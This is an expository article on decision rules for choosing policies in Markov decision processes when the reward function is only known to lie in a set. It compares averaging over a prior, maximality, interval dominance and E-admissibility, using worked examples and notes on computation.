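# Choosing a policy when the reward function is only known to lie in a set

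## Reward functions, policies and sets of rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the theory of sequential choice assumes that the agent already has the right reward function. Often the evidence isn't enough to identify it. A user may give only rough limits on how good or bad things are, or a person's behaviour may fit many goals equally well. The agent then has to act without any grounds for saying how probable each candidate is. Decision theorists have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which a gambler knows what every bet pays but has only a range of probabilities for the outcomes. Their rules for choosing a bet also work for choosing a way of behaving, because of how reward adds up over time.

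### Markov decision processes

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, a starting distribution over states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

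One of Grand-Clément's small examples has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action a₁ leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise, while action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. The agent then returns to the start, and the cycle repeats forever. The reward is 1 for each visit to the good state and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy may mix actions, such as a₁ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4. Policies can also depend on the whole history. When the agent knows the reward function, it gains nothing from randomising or using the history, because there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

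Because the process never ends, the total reward could be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward.

A policy's occupancy measure describes where the agent spends its time. For a state s and an action a, it is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. In the three-state example with γ = 1/2 and p = 3/4, the agent is at the start on every even step if it always picks a₁, so the start has an occupancy of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3. Three quarters of that, 1/2, goes to the good state and the remaining 1/6 to the bad one.

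### Value as reward times occupancy

With the occupancies in hand, working out the value takes one line. The good state pays 1 and has occupancy 1/2, so the policy is worth 1/2. If the good state paid nothing and the bad state paid 3, the same policy would be worth 3 × 1/6, which is again 1/2. In general, writing μ for the occupancy measure of policy π,

V(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. To see why, note that the expected total is a sum over time of expected rewards. The expected reward at step t is itself a sum over pairs: the probability of being at that pair at step t, times the pair's reward. Collecting all the terms that belong to one pair leaves its reward multiplied by a discounted sum of probabilities, and that sum is the occupancy.

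The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition rule, and the reward function plays no part in it. Value is therefore linear in reward. If the reward function is a mixture of two others, the value is the same mixture of two values:

V(π, w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂) = w·V(π, r₁) + (1 − w)·V(π, r₂).

The same formula gives the expected payoff of a bet on a coin. If the bet pays x on heads and y on tails, and heads has probability p, the expected payoff is px + (1 − p)y. A policy corresponds to the bet, its values under the two base rewards to the two payoffs, and the weight w to the probability of heads. A range of rewards then corresponds to a range of probabilities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) allow only reward functions whose numbers are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs, so each one is formally a probability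 distribution. They do this to fix the scale. Without such a convention, a reward function, unlike a probability distribution, can be doubled or have a constant added to it without changing which policies are best.

The correspondence requires the agent to know the transition probabilities and be uncertain only about the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse and involves products of those probabilities when the process runs for several steps. An equal mixture of two transition rules therefore need not give the average of the policy's values under each.

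Value is also linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope (a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners), whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, usually a randomised one, and its value is the same weighted average under every reward function. Mixing therefore never beats the best deterministic policy when the reward is known, but it can improve the worst case when there are several candidate rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one candidate assigns a reward of 1 to the first action only and the other assigns 1 to the second only. Choosing each action half the time guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 per step under either candidate, while always choosing the same action may yield nothing.

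### Where sets of rewards come from

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) gives three reasons why people find reward functions hard to write down. First, saying which of two things is better is much easier than saying by how much. Second, the function needs a number for every state-action pair, and there may be thousands of them. Third, people confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states, though only the former belongs in the reward.

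Regan and Boutilier therefore let the user give an upper and a lower limit for each number. With only these limits, the candidates fill a box that has one dimension per pair. An answer to a question like "is this reward at least b?" tightens one of the limits. A judgement that one course of events is better than another means that one discounted sum of rewards exceeds another, which removes the candidates on one side of a plane. Sets made this way are convex. They may not need to be small, because even loose limits, together with the transition rule, can be enough to prove that some regions of the state space are worse than others.

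How much a modeller can infer from a single answer depends on what else the modeller assumes. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes someone who compares options scored on three criteria and prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share never affects the comparison, this person must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The answer and this assumption together don't determine whether they prefer (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2).

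Watching someone act leaves even more open. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work back from behaviour to the reward function behind it, and its basic difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Researchers in the field call the collection of all of them the feasible set. If the demonstrator acts optimally and has occupancy measure d, a reward function r is feasible when no policy would earn more:

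r · d ≥ r · d′ for every possible occupancy measure d′.

Every d′ contributes one linear inequality, so this set is convex as well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, spell out what the inequalities leave free. For a deterministic demonstrator whose choice is on record in every state, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

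r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) + A(s, a).

V can be any list of numbers, one per state. A is zero for the demonstrated action and can be zero or any negative number for the others. The demonstrations determine only which entries of A must be zero.

Even a richer model of the demonstrator leaves the reward partly undetermined. Suppose the demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. The action frequencies then carry information about strength of preference. Under the standard exponential version of this assumption, they determine A completely but leave V free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this result as a theorem: expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, meaning an arbitrary number attached to each state.

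Which reward function explains the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't matter while the agent can copy that behaviour, but it does when the surroundings change. For example, someone who always chooses a warm, quiet reading room over a cold, noisy one may care about warmth, quiet or both. In a building where the warm room is noisy and the cold one is quiet, the better room for them depends on how much they care about each.

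Kim and colleagues extend the feasible set to demonstrators who make mistakes. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the optimum, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks whenever ε is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls on other pairs. This condition is demanding, though it is only a sufficient one. If earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and a tenth of the new demonstrator's occupancy falls on other pairs, ε has to be below 0.005 for the result to apply, on a scale where all the rewards sum to 1.

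The declared limits matter because one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. No demonstration can rule out some candidates, such as a reward function that gives every pair the same number and so makes all policies equally good. Experiments by Kim and colleagues in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model agreed with their theory, but they had to add further criteria to choose a usable reward from the set.

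### One unknown reward, or no single reward

So far the set has represented ignorance about which reward function is correct, because the evidence is not enough to identify it. A set can also describe a person who has no single reward function. Cailloux and Destercke describe the difference as "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". In their example, a gardener chooses vegetables by taste, yield and price, and may have no rate at which better taste makes up for a higher price.

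They also review evidence that many preferences are like this. In one study, psychologists described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent gave a figure that implied they preferred the full clean-up. Random variation would not shift the answers so far in one direction. Someone who believes people have hidden true preferences could reply that one of the two procedures distorts them, but would then have to say which.

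The two readings call for different inferences. Suppose an agent learns that a person prefers nothing in the menu {a, b, c} to a. If the person has a complete ranking without ties that the agent does not know, a must be better than b and c. If the ranking itself has gaps, it follows only that neither b nor c is better than a. Questions can in principle remove the agent's ignorance entirely, whereas a person who is torn may still be torn after answering them. A probability distribution over the set can express degrees of belief about which reward function is the right one. If there is no single right one, the numbers can only be weights on the competing values, and whoever sets them has settled the conflict on the person's behalf.

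### Averaging over a prior

When one reward in the set is true but unknown, the textbook response is to place a prior over the set, a probability distribution that expresses belief, and maximise average value. Lazzati and Metelli sort the ways of acting on a feasible set into three groups, with averaging as the middle course. Best-case methods take any one reward from the set and follow its optimal policy, which works if that reward happens to be a good guess. Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall, where the shortfall under a reward is the value lost by not following that reward's best policy. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and it needs some limit on the size of rewards, because shortfalls in an unbounded set have no maximum. Average methods weight the rewards and minimise the mean shortfall. Lazzati and Metelli consider the best-case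 approach too hopeful and the worst-case approach hard to compute and potentially too conservative.

Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its mean value over the set equals its value under the mean reward. Its mean shortfall is the mean of the best attainable values, which doesn't depend on the policy, minus the policy's own mean value. The agent can therefore minimize mean shortfall by computing the weighted average of the rewards, called the centroid, and planning as if it were the true reward. For an optimal demonstrator and the prior that Lazzati and Metelli propose, the centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited, 0 to any other action there, and the same intermediate reward to every action in unvisited states.

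In their simulations, a demonstrator on a 10-by-10 grid moves right for a few steps and stops. The agent then has to act in a grid where every arrow action pushes the opposite way. The recordings fit two aims: taking the same actions in the same cells, or reaching the cells on the right, which would now require the left arrow. Under the centroid, the agent tries to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

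The result depends heavily on the prior, and a neutral prior is hard to choose. A common choice spreads probability evenly over all rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Their example has two states with two actions each. In state 1 the agent can stay or move to state 2, and in state 2 both actions keep it there, for different rewards. A prior that favoured none of the four deterministic policies would make each optimal with probability 1/4. When the discount factor is close to 1, staying in state 1 and taking the first action in state 2 is optimal if the reward for staying is at least that of the first action in state 2, and that reward is at least that of the second. The three rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, so they fall in this order with probability 1/6. By the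 same reasoning, each of the two policies that leave state 1 is optimal with probability 1/3, so the prior gives odds of two to one in favour of moving.

This is arguably not a fault. State 2 offers two chances of a high reward and staying in state 1 offers only one, so someone who believes the uniform prior should expect to do better by moving. Perhaps treating rewards evenly and treating policies evenly are different requirements, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Lazzati and Metelli choose to treat policies evenly, and build priors that do so by limiting the values that a reward function can produce instead of the rewards themselves. But these priors depend on the environment, so a prior that treats policies evenly where the demonstrations took place may not do so where the agent has to act. Lazzati and Metelli also present the prior as a mathematical tool for striking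 a compromise, not as a belief about the demonstrator.

Someone who wants to act only on what the evidence supports might reasonably decline to put a prior on the set. Averaging also discards information. Since only the mean reward counts, a prior concentrated on the middle of the set and a prior split between two opposite extremes can lead to the same policy. A committed Bayesian sees nothing wrong with that. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because they want a guarantee on the loss under whichever reward turns out to be right, which an expected value does not provide. Even without a prior, however, someone has to choose the boundary of the set, and that choice can be arbitrary too. Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case methods use limits of −1 and 1 without knowing what bias these introduce.

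### Six policies and an uncertain weight

A small example from Troffaes (2007), *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes the main choice rules. It has six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Here the bets become six policies, and the payoffs on heads and tails become the policies' values under two base rewards, r₁ and r₂. The true reward is w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, and the agent knows only that w lies between 0.28 and 0.7. A process with one state, six actions and a single step would produce these values.

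| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Value at w = 0.28 | Value at w = 0.7 | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | w from 2/3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | w from 0.28 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | w from 0.4 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | no w in the range |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no w in the range |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | no w in the range |

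Each policy's value is a straight line in w, so its highest and lowest values over the range are at the two ends. Setting two policies' values equal gives the switching points. Policy 2 is worth 4 − 4w and policy 3 is worth 2 + w, so they are equal at w = 0.4. Policy 1 is worth 4w and overtakes policy 3 at w = 2/3. Policy 6 would overtake policy 1 only at w = 0.75, which is outside the range. Policy 5 comes closest to being best at w = 0.4, where it is worth 2.35 and policies 2 and 3 are each worth 2.4. The agent can choose only among these six policies. If it could also randomise among them, the available pairs of values would include every weighted average of the six pairs.

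An agent with a uniform prior over w would plan for the mean, 0.49, and choose policy 3. With a prior mean of 0.39 it would choose policy 2, and with a prior mean of 0.68, policy 1. Troffaes objects to maximising expected value here because any particular weight is arbitrary and the recommendation changes with the weight. Close to a switching point, though, the choice hardly matters if the weight is right. At w = 0.39, policy 2 is worth 2.44 and policy 3 is worth 2.39. The choice matters much more if the weight is wrong, since an agent that settles on 0.39 and follows policy 2 gets 1.2 if w is in fact 0.7, whereas policy 3 would have earned 2.7.

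## Maximality and interval dominance: two tests for when one policy beats another

Some comparisons between policies have the same result at every possible weight. In Troffaes's example, policy 1 has value 4w and policy 6 has value 4.4w − 0.3. Policy 1 leads by 0.3 − 0.4w, which falls from 0.188 at w = 0.28 to 0.02 at w = 0.7 but is always positive. An agent can therefore reject policy 6 without deciding which weight is right. Maximality and interval dominance both reject policies for this kind of reason and permit the rest, often leaving several. Interval dominance is the cruder rule and does not reject policy 6.

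### Maximality

Let R be a closed and bounded reward set. Policy π′ dominates policy π if

V(π′, r) − V(π, r) > 0 for every reward function r in R.

Maximality permits every policy that no available alternative dominates, meaning that no single alternative is better under every reward function in the set. A policy can therefore be permitted even if one alternative beats it under half of the reward functions and a different one beats it under the other half.

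The difference in value between two policies is linear in r because each policy's value is linear in r. If R is convex and has finitely many corners, the smallest difference occurs at a corner, so the agent only has to check the corners. In the six-policy example, the corners are w = 0.28 and w = 0.7. Linearity also means that adding weighted averages of rewards already in the set never changes the result.

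Policy 1 dominates policy 6, as the margin above shows. Policy 5 dominates policy 4, because policy 5 is worth 2.35 under every weight and policy 4 is never worth more than 2.30. Against any given rival, each of the other four policies does at least as well under some weight in the range, so maximality permits policies 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Dominance is transitive. If A beats B under every reward and B beats C under every reward, then A beats C under every reward. On a finite list, it follows that each rejected policy is dominated by at least one permitted policy, and that the rule never rejects everything. Being unranked, meaning that neither policy dominates the other, is not transitive. Policy 5 is unranked against both policy 1 and policy 6, yet policy 1 dominates policy 6. Being unranked is therefore not the same as being equally good, because if policy 5 were exactly as good as both 1 and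 6, those two would be equally good as well.

Kim and colleagues' feasible sets always include a constant reward function, under which all policies tie, so maximality as defined above, with its strict inequality, permits every policy. A looser version avoids this by also counting π′ as better when it is at least as good under every reward and better under at least one. De Cooman and Troffaes (2005) include a similar clause in their definition in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*. If a demonstrator behaved optimally and the agent can follow the same policy in the same surroundings, the looser version rejects every policy that does worse than the demonstrator's under some candidate reward. The two versions agree where there are no ties, as in the six-policy example.

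### Interval dominance

For interval dominance, the agent works out the range of values each policy can have over R and compares the ranges. Policy π′ beats π if

min V(π′, r) > max V(π, r),

where the minimum and the maximum are each taken separately over R. A policy survives if its highest value is at least as great as the best guaranteed value, meaning the largest of all the policies' lowest values. In the example policy 5 has the best guaranteed value, 2.35.

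| Policy | Range of value | Interval dominance | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 to 2.80 | permits | permits |
| 2 | 1.20 to 2.88 | permits | permits |
| 3 | 2.28 to 2.70 | permits | permits |
| 4 | 1.25 to 2.30 | rejects | rejects (5 dominates it) |
| 5 | 2.35 to 2.35 | permits | permits |
| 6 | 0.93 to 2.78 | permits | rejects (1 dominates it) |

Every policy that maximality permits also survives interval dominance. To prove this, suppose interval dominance rejects π because of π′. Then for any reward r in the set,

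V(π′, r) ≥ min V(π′) > max V(π) ≥ V(π, r).

So π′ is better than π under every r, which means π′ dominates π and maximality rejects π too.

Policy 6 shows that the converse fails. Interval dominance would reject it in favour of policy 1 only if policy 1's lowest value, 1.12, exceeded policy 6's highest, 2.78. But policy 1 is worth 1.12 only at w = 0.28, and policy 6 is worth 2.78 only at w = 0.7, so no single reward function produces both values. At w = 0.28 policy 6 is worth 0.93, and at w = 0.7 policy 1 is worth 2.80, so policy 1 beats policy 6 whenever the same reward applies to both. If one policy in a pair has the same value under every reward, as policy 5 does, this mismatch can't arise and the two tests agree about that pair.

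How much interval dominance misses depends on how much the policies have in common. Suppose two routes share a first stage worth somewhere between 0 and 10, after which one route earns a further 2 for certain and the other a further 1. Their ranges are 2 to 12 and 1 to 11. These overlap almost completely, although one route is better by exactly 1 under every reward. If the reward set is a box, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each state-action pair, and the policies have occupancy measures μ′ and μ, the loss has an exact size:

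min [V(π′, r) − V(π, r)] = min V(π′, r) − max V(π, r) + Σ min(μ′, μ)·(u − l).

The left side is the margin for maximality, and the first two terms on the right are the margin for interval dominance. The sum multiplies the occupancy that the two policies share by how uncertain the reward is there. In the example with two routes, adding it raises the interval dominance margin of 2 − 11 = −9 to the true margin of 1. If two policies never take the same action in the same state, the sum is zero and the tests give the same result. Interval dominance is least useful for comparing policies that differ in only a few states, as is common when improving an existing policy.

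Troffaes (2004), in *Learning and Optimal Control of Imprecise Markov Decision Processes by Dynamic Programming*, puts both rules into one framework. The agent splits what it doesn't know into a part that its actions cannot influence and a part that may depend on them. It compares two actions at each possible value of the first part, then takes the worst case. This comparison reduces to interval dominance when the agent treats all the uncertainty as possibly dependent on its actions, and to maximality when none of it depends on them. The right reward function doesn't depend on which policy the agent follows, so on this account maximality is the appropriate test for a reward set. The agent may only be able to use interval dominance, however, if it has just a range of values for each policy, say from separate evaluators, and no record of which reward function produced which value.

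### Incomplete preferences and buying prices

Standard expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Cailloux and Destercke note that even von Neumann and Morgenstern, who built the theory on this axiom, thought it "very dubious" as an idealisation. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it. On Aumann's axioms, preferring x to y implies that x has the higher utility, but a higher utility doesn't imply a preference. Cailloux and Destercke trace the idea of maximality back to that paper. They also describe a 2004 result by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, who represent incomplete preferences over lotteries by a set of utility functions. One lottery is preferred to another when its expected utility is higher under every function in the set. The dominance test for a reward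 set is the same, with policies in place of lotteries.

Peter Walley gave maximality its best-known defence in the 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. As Troffaes explains it, the most an agent with a set of probabilities would pay for a bet is the bet's lowest expected value over the set. Exchanging one bet for another is itself a bet, whose payoff is the new bet's payoff minus the old one's. If the lowest expected value of this difference is positive, the agent would pay to make the exchange, which is a clear sign that it strictly prefers the new bet.

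By this argument, an agent holding policy 6 should pay up to 0.02 to exchange it for policy 1. Interval dominance corresponds to selling policy 6 and buying policy 1 in two separate deals. The lowest price at which the agent would certainly sell policy 6 is 2.78, and the most it would certainly pay for policy 1 is 1.12. Pricing the deals separately doesn't show that the exchange is good.

The price argument doesn't fully carry over to rewards. With a set of probabilities, a payment of 0.02 costs the agent the same whichever outcome occurs, because all payoffs are on one known utility scale. In *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) identify the assumption that this scale is linear as the core of the traditional theory. They also recall their earlier finding that the theory can cover sets of utilities as well as sets of probabilities. But a payment that costs the same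 under every candidate reward function requires something that all the candidates value equally, which may not exist.

Maximality doesn't depend on the price, because the test uses only the sign of the difference between the policies under each reward. If one reward in the set is right and the agent doesn't know which, dominance guarantees that π′ is better under the right one. De Cooman and Troffaes ascribe the corresponding view about probabilities, that the set contains a true but unknown distribution, to robust Bayesians. If the set instead represents a person with several values, π′ is better by each of those values.

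Interval dominance has a more practical background. Troffaes refers readers to a 2003 paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for an account of it. They diagnosed dementia from incomplete cognitive test data with a credal classifier, a program that uses a set of probabilities and can return several possible diagnoses when the data don't support a single one. Interval dominance suits this purpose because it needs only two numbers per option, and a diagnosis kept by mistake may do little harm if a doctor reviews the list.

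### What "permitted" means

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, call an option optimal when the person choosing "is not committed to eliminate it". This is weaker than the usual meaning of "optimal", and "permitted" is a better word. An agent can follow policy 5 without believing it is as good as policy 3, as long as the agent has no reason to prefer policy 3 that holds under every reward in the set.

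The lack may be a gap in the agent's knowledge or in the person's preferences, depending on what the set represents. Walley's reading of a set of probabilities lies somewhere between the two. Cailloux and Destercke report that Walley took the set to model a person's beliefs without assuming that a precise distribution lay behind them.

The most common complaint about maximality is that it permits too much, because it ignores how much better one policy is than another. If policy 5 were not available, policy 4 would be permitted, because none of the remaining policies beats it under every weight. Yet policy 3 beats it for every w above 2/7 (about 0.286), by as much as 1.45 at w = 0.7. Policy 4 is ahead of policy 3 only for w between 0.28 and 0.286, and by at most 0.02. Maximality can therefore permit an agent to risk a large loss for a tiny gain that only a few of the candidate rewards offer.

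Maximality gives no guidance in the extreme case where the set contains both a reward function and its exact opposite. Any policy that does better than another under one of them does worse by the same amount under the other, so no policy dominates any other. A different objection to Policy 5 is that it isn't the best policy for any reward function in the set.

A defender of maximality can reply that the problem is with the set of reward functions. Anyone who thinks a weight of 0.28 is too unlikely to justify policy 4 has information that the set leaves out, and can either narrow the range or adopt a prior. This reply seems right when such information exists, but it is less convincing when the limits of the range were a rough guess, because a shift of less than 0.01 in one limit would then determine whether policy 4 is acceptable. Weighing the size of losses without a prior requires a different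 kind of rule.

When new evidence removes rewards from the set R, neither maximality nor interval dominance can permit a policy it previously rejected. A policy that is better under every reward in R is also better under every reward in a subset of R, and each policy's range of values can only shrink. Troffaes counts this consistency as an advantage over maximising worst-case value, which can switch to a policy it previously rejected. Suppose the agent learns that w is at least 0.5. Policy 3 now dominates policies 2 and 5, so maximality permits only 1 and 3. Interval dominance permits 1, 3 and 6. Maximising worst-case value would switch from policy 5 to policy 3.

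### Computing the permitted policies

When the reward set has more than two corners, finding the smallest difference usually takes a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) gives an example that carries over directly. Three base rewards have weights p₁ from 0.1 to 0.35, p₂ from 0.2 to 0.4 and p₃ from 0.35 to 0.65, which add up to 1. One policy is worth 0, 5 and 8 under the three base rewards, and another is worth 2, 6 and 5. Their ranges are 4.30 to 6.45 and 4.15 to 5.10, so interval dominance does not rank them. The first policy's value minus the second's is 3p₃ − 2p₁ − p₂. This is smallest when p₃ is at its minimum of 0.35 and p₁ is at its maximum of 0.35, which leaves 0.3 for p₂. The smallest difference is therefore 0.05, which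 is positive, so the first policy dominates the second.

For a list of n policies, interval dominance requires solving about 2n linear programs, one for each end of each policy's range. Maximality requires up to n² − n, one for every ordered pair of policies. With 1,000 policies, that is about 2,000 programs for interval dominance and up to 999,000 for maximality.

Nakharutai and colleagues describe ways to narrow the gap by skipping comparisons. Once an algorithm has rejected a policy, it can stop comparing others with it, because any policy that the rejected one dominates is also dominated by some permitted policy. The algorithm can also pick any one reward from the set and sort the policies by their value under it. A policy that dominates another must do better under this reward too, so each policy needs testing only against those strictly ahead of it. This removes half of the comparisons,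 and the top policy needs no test. The number of programs then lies between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2.

Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer proposed a different method in 2017, which Nakharutai and colleagues also tested. For each policy π, it solves one program to find a list of rewards from the set, one for each rival, such that π does at least as well as each rival under that rival's reward. If such a list exists, no rival dominates π. The method needs only n programs, but each has about n times as many unknowns.

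Because maximality never permits a policy that interval dominance rejects, Troffaes suggested using interval dominance as a quick first filter. Nakharutai and colleagues benchmarked three algorithms for maximality on randomly generated problems, and the filter sped up only the one by Jansen and colleagues. Nakharutai and colleagues' own algorithm, with sorting and no filter, was the fastest in every scenario. Presumably an algorithm that already rejects bad options early gains little from a separate filter. In a later paper that covers interval dominance itself, *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance* (2021), the same three researchers, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, stop each linear program as soon as its running bounds settle the comparison. This helped except when the set of probabilities had many more constraints than there were options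 and outcomes.

All of these methods start from a list of options, and in a decision process of any size nobody can write the list down. A grid of 10 by 10 cells with four moves in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. It is still possible to test a given policy, because values are linear in occupancy measures as well as in rewards. Let μ be the occupancy measure of the policy π under test, ρ the starting distribution and r₁, …, r_m the corners of the reward set. Treat the occupancy measure μ′ of a possible rival as unknown, and maximise a number t subject to

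Σ_a μ′(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′)·μ′(s′, a′) for every state s,

μ′(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,

Σ (μ′(s, a) − μ(s, a))·r_i(s, a) ≥ t for every corner r_i.

The equations set the occupancy of each state equal to what starts there plus what flows in from earlier states. Together with the condition that no occupancy is negative, they describe exactly the occupancy measures of possible policies. The last line requires the rival to be ahead by at least t at every corner. The maximum is never below 0, because μ′ = μ satisfies every constraint with t = 0. If the maximum is positive, the policy that takes actions in each state in proportion to the solution's μ′ dominates π. For the grid, the program has 401 unknowns. A box with separate limits for 400 rewards has 2⁴⁰⁰ corners, far too many to list, but linear programming duality replaces the list with one extra unknown for each inequality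 that defines the set.

This program includes randomised policies among the possible rivals, so it can reject a policy that no deterministic policy dominates. It tests one policy at a time and doesn't list all the permitted ones. But the agent can easily find one permitted policy by picking any reward in the set and planning as if it were the true one.

### Planning backwards

The usual way to avoid listing policies is dynamic programming, in which the agent works backwards from the last decision and discards bad continuations along the way. De Cooman and Troffaes studied when this is valid for a system whose dynamics are known but whose gains depend on an unknown parameter, which is very close to knowing only a set of possible reward functions. They identified two conditions. The first, the principle of optimality, is that if the rule permits a whole plan from the start, it must also permit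 the rest of that plan from every later point the plan reaches. Otherwise the agent may discard a continuation that belongs to a permitted plan. The second is that deleting rejected plans must not change which of the remaining plans the rule permits.

Maximality satisfies both under mild conditions. If two plans begin the same way, their common part cancels in the difference between their values, so a continuation that dominates another still dominates it after any shared beginning. The argument also works when transitions are random but their probabilities are known. If the agent reaches a state at step t with probability q, switching to a dominating continuation there changes the plan's value by γᵗ·q times the difference between the continuations' values, which is positive under every reward as long as q is positive.

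The principle of optimality fails for interval dominance. In de Cooman and Troffaes's counterexample, an agent takes a first step worth 2 in one possible case and 0 in the other. It then chooses between β, worth 0 in both cases, and γ, worth −1 in both. At that point interval dominance rejects γ. From the start, however, the plan ending in β is worth 2 or 0 and the plan ending in γ is worth 1 or −1, so the ranges overlap and interval dominance permits the plan ending in γ. The counterexample only works without the extra clause that de Cooman and Troffaes include in their formal definitions of both maximality and interval dominance. The clause would reject the plan ending in γ from the start too, because that plan is worth less than the other in both cases. For a reward set, though, adding the clause would turn interval dominance into the looser version of maximality.

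The six policies show the same failure. Suppose that all of them are preceded by a step worth 0 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, with no discounting. The step adds 1 − w to the value of every policy. Policy 4's total, including the step, is then 4 − 3.5w, which reaches 3.02 at w = 0.28, while the best guaranteed total is 3, from policy 3. Interval dominance therefore permits policy 4 before the agent takes the step but rejects it afterwards. Maximality rejects it both times, because policy 5's lead over policy 4 is the same with or without the step.

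These failures affect methods proposed for actual planning. Harmanec (1999), in *A generalization of the concept of Markov decision process to imprecise probabilities*, offered an early procedure for solving decision processes with interval utilities. De Cooman and Troffaes criticise a later version that works backwards with interval dominance, because it can return different policies from those that interval dominance permits when applied to whole policies. Kikuti and colleagues found a similar conflict in a decision tree with chance events, but they still favour working backwards because the alternative is to list every strategy. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, extended the analysis to any choice rule and any kind of reward.

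Even under maximality, working backwards can take a lot of computation. If the reward is known, the agent only has to remember one best continuation from each state. With a reward set, it has to keep every undominated continuation and test their combinations again at each earlier decision. Kikuti and colleagues point out that if a chance event leads to three decisions with two surviving continuations each, the agent has eight combinations to compare.

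## E-admissibility: keeping only policies that are best for some reward

Maximality permits policy 5 even though it isn't the best policy at any weight in the range. E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") permits a policy only if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set, which rules out policy 5.

### The rule and where it comes from

E-admissibility permits policy π if there is a reward function r in R such that

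V(π, r) ≥ V(π′, r) for every available policy π′.

Maximality is a weaker condition than E-admissibility. It requires π to do at least as well as each rival under some reward, but the reward can be different for each rival. Policy 5 does at least as well as policy 2 when w is 0.4125 or more, and at least as well as policy 3 when w is 0.35 or less. No weight meets both conditions, so policy 5 is maximal but not E-admissible. Every E-admissible policy is maximal, because a policy that is best under some reward has no rival that beats it under every reward. In the six-policy example, policies 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible.

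The statistician I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1952. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, also find it in Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which calls an option that is never best "superfluous". The philosopher Isaac Levi named the rule and defended it most fully, in a 1974 paper and a 1980 book. Levi wrote mainly about sets of probabilities, but his theory also allows a set of utility functions. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he pairs every probability distribution the agent has not ruled out with every utility function it has not ruled out, and permits any option that is best for at least one pair. When the transition probabilities are known and only the reward is uncertain, this is the rule defined above.

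Levi separates two kinds of agent who might use such a set. One is committed to a single weight but can't say exactly what it is. This agent should use the same weight for all its choices, even if it has to pick one. The other has found that the evidence doesn't rule out any weight in the range, so it may act on different weights at different times. Levi argues that both agents should refuse an option that no weight makes best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

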